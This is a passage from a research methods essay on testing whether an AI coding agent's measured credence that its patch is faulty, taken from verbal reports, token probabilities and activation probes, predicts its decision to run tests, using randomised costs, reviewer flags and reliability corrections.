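Timing mattered even more for Claude Opus 4.5. Its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through the work, 17% at three quarters, and 61% for the finished patch. Researchers who could choose among estimates like these afterwards would often find one that matched what the agent did.

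The best time to measure the agent's belief is after it has finished the patch but before it starts to consider testing it. A later measurement may detect its decision about testing instead of the belief. In the grid-world experiment by Okcu and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b stated its choice of move while reasoning in 753 decisions. In almost all of them, its preference had settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

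The prediction also needs a definite form. One option is

logit Pr(test) = α + β × logit(p) − γ × logit(τ),

where p is the measured credence, τ is the threshold implied by the costs, and α, β and γ are constants that the researchers estimate. An agent that minimised expected cost, with a little randomness, would have an α near zero and equal, positive values of β and γ. If β is zero, the measured credence has no relation to the choices. If γ is zero, the agent ignores the stakes. Smolin and Wilder used a version in which β and γ were the same, which can't distinguish these two failures. The researchers should also state beforehand how much the credence must improve predictions to count as useful, such as a 5% reduction in log loss on programs they haven't used before.

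### Randomising the costs and the evidence

The researchers should set the cost of a bug at random for each patch. If they took costs from real projects, the most expensive bugs might be in the most complicated programs, where the agent would also have more doubts about its work. They then couldn't tell whether the agent tested a patch because a bug would be expensive or because it doubted that the patch was correct.

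With a test cost of 5, bug costs of 60, 20, 10 and 6 give thresholds of about 8%, 25%, 50% and 83%. The two highest are worth including because Smolin and Wilder's thresholds went no higher than 33%. But the thresholds also have to fall within the range of credences that the agent reports. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average. An agent that always reported a 1% chance of a bug should submit without testing at all four bug costs, so its reports couldn't predict which patches it would test. If most credences in a pilot study are between 20% and 40%, a bug cost of 17, with a threshold of about 29%, would be more informative than 60 or 10.

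Researchers can vary the evidence with an automatic reviewer that flags 80% of faulty patches and 20% of sound ones. They run the test suite without showing the agent the outcome, then randomly decide whether to flag the patch, using the rate for faulty or sound patches depending on the outcome. They tell the agent whether the patch was flagged and what the reviewer's error rates are. If the agent's credence that the patch is faulty is 30% before the review, by Bayes' rule it should rise to 63% after a flag and fall to 10% without one.

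Given these numbers, the flag should change the agent's decision only at bug costs of 20 and 10. At a cost of 60, the agent should test with or without a flag, since both credences are above 8%. At a cost of 6, it should submit either way. An agent that had merely learned to run tests after reading the word "flagged" would do so at every cost, including 6.

Researchers can copy the agent's conversation and files, draw a new flag for each copy, and compare flagged and unflagged copies of the same patch. The program, the patch and the difficulty of the task are identical across copies, so none of them can make the credence and the action vary together. The flags are still truthful because each has the stated accuracy.

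### Asking a copy of the agent

Asking an agent about bugs might prompt it to run the tests. Economists have studied whether asking people about their beliefs changes their behavior, with inconsistent results. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021) reports that in public goods games, where players choose how much to contribute to a common fund, asking for beliefs lowered contributions in one experiment, raised them in another and made no difference in a third. It also cites an experiment in which asking changed how people played a repeated game, but only in the early rounds and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs.

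Choosing an action first can also influence the beliefs people report afterward. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) lists several ways this might distort the report. For example, people may adjust their stated beliefs to justify what they did, or the chosen action may come to seem more likely. Charness and colleagues advise researchers to begin with whichever answer matters most to the study.

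With a language model, researchers don't have to choose whether to measure the belief or the action first. When the agent finishes its patch, they can copy the conversation, ask the copy how likely the patch is to have a bug, and let the original continue without the question. Separate copies can reason to different answers, so researchers should ask several and average the results. They should tell only some of the copies beforehand how serious a bug would be. If the reported chance of a bug rises with how serious the bug would be, the report probably reflects caution as well as belief.

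In a random quarter of cases, the researchers could ask the agent about its beliefs in the same conversation where it does its work. Suppose the agent tests 40% of patches when it isn't asked and 55% when it is. The 15-point difference would measure how much asking changes the agent's behavior, and would be a reason for caution about monitoring working agents this way.

### Three measures of one belief

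The copy gives its verbal report as a number from 0 to 100. The study doesn't need to reward accurate answers. Charness and colleagues conclude that, with people, plain questions seem to work about as well as rather complex payment schemes. Rewards can also distort reports when the same event determines both the reward and another payoff. A cautious person who loses money if a patch fails could insure against the loss by exaggerating the chance of failure, because the exaggerated forecast would earn a larger reward if the patch did fail.

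When the measure of belief is answer-token probability, one copy of the model answers yes or no to "Will this patch fail the suite?" and another to "Will this patch pass the suite?" The answer probabilities from each copy imply a chance of failure, and averaging the two chances reduces the effect of any general tendency to say yes.

The probe reads activations at the same moment, so this part of the study requires an open model. The researchers train it on whether earlier patches failed the test suite. They don't train it on whether the agent tested those patches, because it would then detect the agent's decisions rather than its beliefs. Patches to the same program share a lot of code, so the researchers should test the probe only on programs that weren't in its training data.

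They can then compare all three measures on the same new patches, calculating the AUROC separately at each bug cost. Since errors of scale don't affect AUROC, they should also report how often each measure predicts the action correctly, using both the original numbers and numbers rescaled on the training patches.

### Finding out what the agent wants

When a person's or a model's actions don't match its measured credence, the cause may be its preferences rather than a bad measure. Schlag and colleagues knew of no comparison of belief measures in which researchers had seriously tried to measure the subjects' preferences.

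In the coding study, the researchers can measure the agent's preferences with trials in which the risk is known. They tell the agent that 20 of 100 patches fail the suite, that they have picked one at random, and that the agent can't look at it. The costs are the same as in the main study. They can vary the number of faulty patches to find the risk at which the agent starts to test. If it starts at 25% when a bug costs 60, it is acting as if a bug cost only 20.

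Some small models can follow this kind of rule. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize. Each check of a box reduces the final reward by a fixed proportion, and the model can guess at any time. If each check leaves 80% of the reward, the model should guess once it is more than 80% sure of a box. Qwen3-8B could follow the best strategy when the prompt gave the probabilities.

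The same work shows why the known-risk trials can't replace the main ones. In one task, an agent had to open a data file of unknown format, and could either accept a penalty to check the format or guess the format and run its code. The agent behaved differently when it was given estimated probabilities. So, as with the coin tosses in the betting experiment, an agent may weigh the trade-offs properly only when it is given the probability. Schlag and colleagues similarly worry that people may not treat a probability they are told the same way as one they arrive at themselves.

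### New tasks and simpler predictors

A formula that works only on the prompts used to fit it may depend on their wording. The researchers could fit α, β and γ on repairs to faulty programs, with the costs stated in units or in minutes of an engineer's time. They would then test the formula on a different type of task, such as adding a feature, and with prompts that state the threshold directly.

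Researchers should also hold out a different action. For example, the agent could choose between releasing a patch to all customers at once and releasing it to 1% of them first, with costs set so that the credence thresholds are the same as before. If the measure tracks the agent's credence that the patch is faulty, it should predict both when the agent runs tests and when it releases the patch cautiously. A measure that predicts only the tests may be detecting an inclination to run tests.

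To measure incremental validity, the researchers first predict the agent's choices from the bug cost, the flag, the text of the task and patch, the number of lines changed, and how often other attempts at the task have failed. They should also include the number of steps the agent has taken so far, which Lin and colleagues used as their baseline. Then they add another model's credence about the same patch, and finally the agent's own credence. Only the improvement from this last addition shows that the observer gains from asking this particular agent.

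That improvement may be hard to detect. Before work began on Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure 87% of the time, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. The models probably agreed so often because each usually expected to succeed. When they reviewed finished patches with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed only 44% of the time. Researchers could use such a prompt in a pilot study to find patches on which models disagree, then include more such patches in the main study.

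### Changing the belief

The reviewer's flag changes the agent's credence, but it is also a comment on the agent's work, so it might encourage the agent to be careful regardless of what it believes. Another arm of the study could change the risk of a bug in a different way.

Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, changed people's beliefs to see whether their choices would change. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. The researchers altered the amount that came back and told the first player about the alteration. This changed the first player's beliefs for a reason unrelated to that player's character, and the resulting change in behaviour indicated that beliefs influenced choices.

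In the coding study, a program could damage some finished patches so that they fail the suite. The researchers would randomly assign each patch a 5% or 50% chance of damage, and tell the agent that chance but not whether its patch was damaged. If the agent's credence in a bug was 20% beforehand, it should rise to 24% when the chance of damage is 5% and to 60% when it is 50%. At a bug cost of 10, the agent should submit in the first case and test in the second.

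Suppose the agent reports an average credence of 30% and tests 25% of patches at the low rate, and reports 60% and tests 70% at the high rate. Dividing the 45-point difference in testing by the 30-point difference in credence gives 1.5 extra points of testing for each extra point of credence. This ratio estimates the effect of the belief only if the notice affects testing solely through the credence.

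The researchers can check that assumption by giving some agents a similar notice about a program that rewrites only comments, which don't affect how the code runs. If this notice also leads to more testing without raising the reported credence, then mentioning altered code is enough to prompt a test. With an open model, they could also leave the text unchanged and steer the activations that represent a faulty patch, though such edits have had mixed results so far.

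### Unreliable measurements

Random error makes a belief measure look less predictive than the belief itself. In psychometrics, the reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error. If r is the correlation between two quantities without such error, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

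Suppose the agent's credence truly correlates at 0.9 with its tendency to test, and a single verbal report of that credence has a reliability of 0.5. The researchers estimate the tendency to test by running each decision several times, which gives a reliability of 0.8. The expected correlation between the report and the estimate is 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.57. Someone who didn't know the reliabilities might conclude that the agent often ignores its beliefs.

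If the reports' errors are independent, averaging five of them raises the reliability to 0.83 and the expected correlation to 0.73. The researchers can also divide the observed correlation of 0.57 by √0.4 to recover the true value of 0.9. But this corrected value applies to the underlying credence, and someone who asks the agent only once will still get predictions with a correlation of 0.57.

Differences in reliability can also reverse a comparison between measures. A probe gives the same reading every time it processes the same text, so it has no random error of this kind. Suppose its reading has a true correlation of only 0.7 with the tendency to test. Its observed correlation would be 0.7 × √0.8, or 0.63, which is higher than the 0.57 from a single verbal report but lower than the 0.73 from five.

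Schlag and colleagues point out that repeating a measurement reveals only random errors. An agent that always reported half its credence would be perfectly reliable, even though its reports were systematically too low.

Noise in the simpler predictors can make the agent's credence seem to influence its behavior when it doesn't. Suppose the agent tests more often on difficult tasks, whatever its credence, and the researchers judge difficulty from only two earlier attempts. The credence also reflects difficulty, so adding it would improve their predictions by giving them a second estimate of difficulty, even if it had no effect on how often the agent tests. Basing the difficulty score on 20 attempts per task would make this much less likely.

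### Decisions from the same episode

Suppose the agent works in episodes of 20 patches to one program, and the researchers collect 2,000 decisions from 100 episodes. Decisions within an episode tend to be alike. The program may be unusually messy, or an early failure may make the agent cautious for the rest of the episode.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between episodes. If it is 0.3, the number of independent decisions that would give an equally precise average is

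2,000 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3) = 2,000 / 6.7 ≈ 300.

If the agent tested half the patches, the true margin of error would be nearly 6 percentage points, but treating all 2,000 decisions as independent would give a margin of about 2.

Adding episodes helps much more than lengthening them. Doubling the episodes' length to 40 patches would double the number of decisions to collect but raise the equivalent number of independent decisions only from about 300 to 315. Running 200 episodes of 20 patches instead would raise it to about 600. To calculate margins of error, the researchers can repeatedly resample whole episodes instead of single decisions, as Okcu and colleagues did with their grid-world attempts.

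The loss is much smaller for comparisons within an episode. If the bug cost varies at random from patch to patch, each episode contains decisions at every cost. An agent's general caution affects all of those decisions, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. If each episode had a single bug cost, that caution would be mixed up with the effect of the cost. The researchers should still check whether a high cost on one patch affects the decision about the next.

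Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest roughly how many tasks a study needs. With 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before it started had an AUROC of 0.62 for predicting success, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Its assessments of finished patches had an AUROC of 0.58, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.70. That is too few tasks to determine which was better. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 400 independent tasks, or many more decisions if the decisions came in long episodes.

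### Reading the results

The known-risk trials let researchers interpret failures that would otherwise be ambiguous. Suppose a bug costs 60 and the agent starts testing when its reported credence reaches 4%, half the correct threshold. If it also starts at 4% when the researchers tell it the risk, it is more averse to bugs than its instructions require. If it starts at the correct 8% when told the risk, its reported credences are probably half what they should be. The table gives the most natural reading of this and other results.

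| Result | Counts against | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| One measure predicts the tests well and another doesn't | The weaker measure | Something that guides the choice is measurable, but the weaker measure misses it |
| The agent switches at the wrong credence in both the main and known-risk trials | The assumed preferences | The agent weighs the costs differently from its instructions |
| The agent switches at the wrong credence only in the main trials | The scale of the measure | The reports are consistently too high or too low |
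| The agent's credence predicts no better than another model's | Incremental validity | The agent may act on its belief, but an observer gains little by measuring it |
| The damage notice changes the reported credence but not the tests, even when the threshold lies between the two credences | The causal role of the reported credence | The report and the choice respond to different things |
| A flag leads to equally more testing at every bug cost | The attribution of belief | The agent seems to follow a rule about flags |
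| The credence predicts tests but not cautious releases | The attribution of belief | The measure seems to detect a habit of testing |

Occasional mismatches between a model's measured beliefs and its actions are only weak evidence against the measure, since people don't always act on their stated beliefs either. In one experiment that Charness and colleagues cite, people with more extreme beliefs acted on them more consistently. Researchers should therefore report how agreement varies with the belief's distance from the threshold at which the best action changes, because a mismatch close to it barely lowers the agent's expected payoff.

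There is little reason to say that the agent acts on a belief about the patch if it handles known risks correctly, all three measures fail to predict its tests even after averaging, and evidence of a bug affects its choices in a way that no single credence could explain. It could still have such a belief without acting on it. Charness and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that a die is biased but bets as if it were fair, because the returns are easier to calculate. Similarly, if the agent tested every tenth patch to avoid the calculation, a probe might correctly read its belief about each patch but still not predict which ones it tested.
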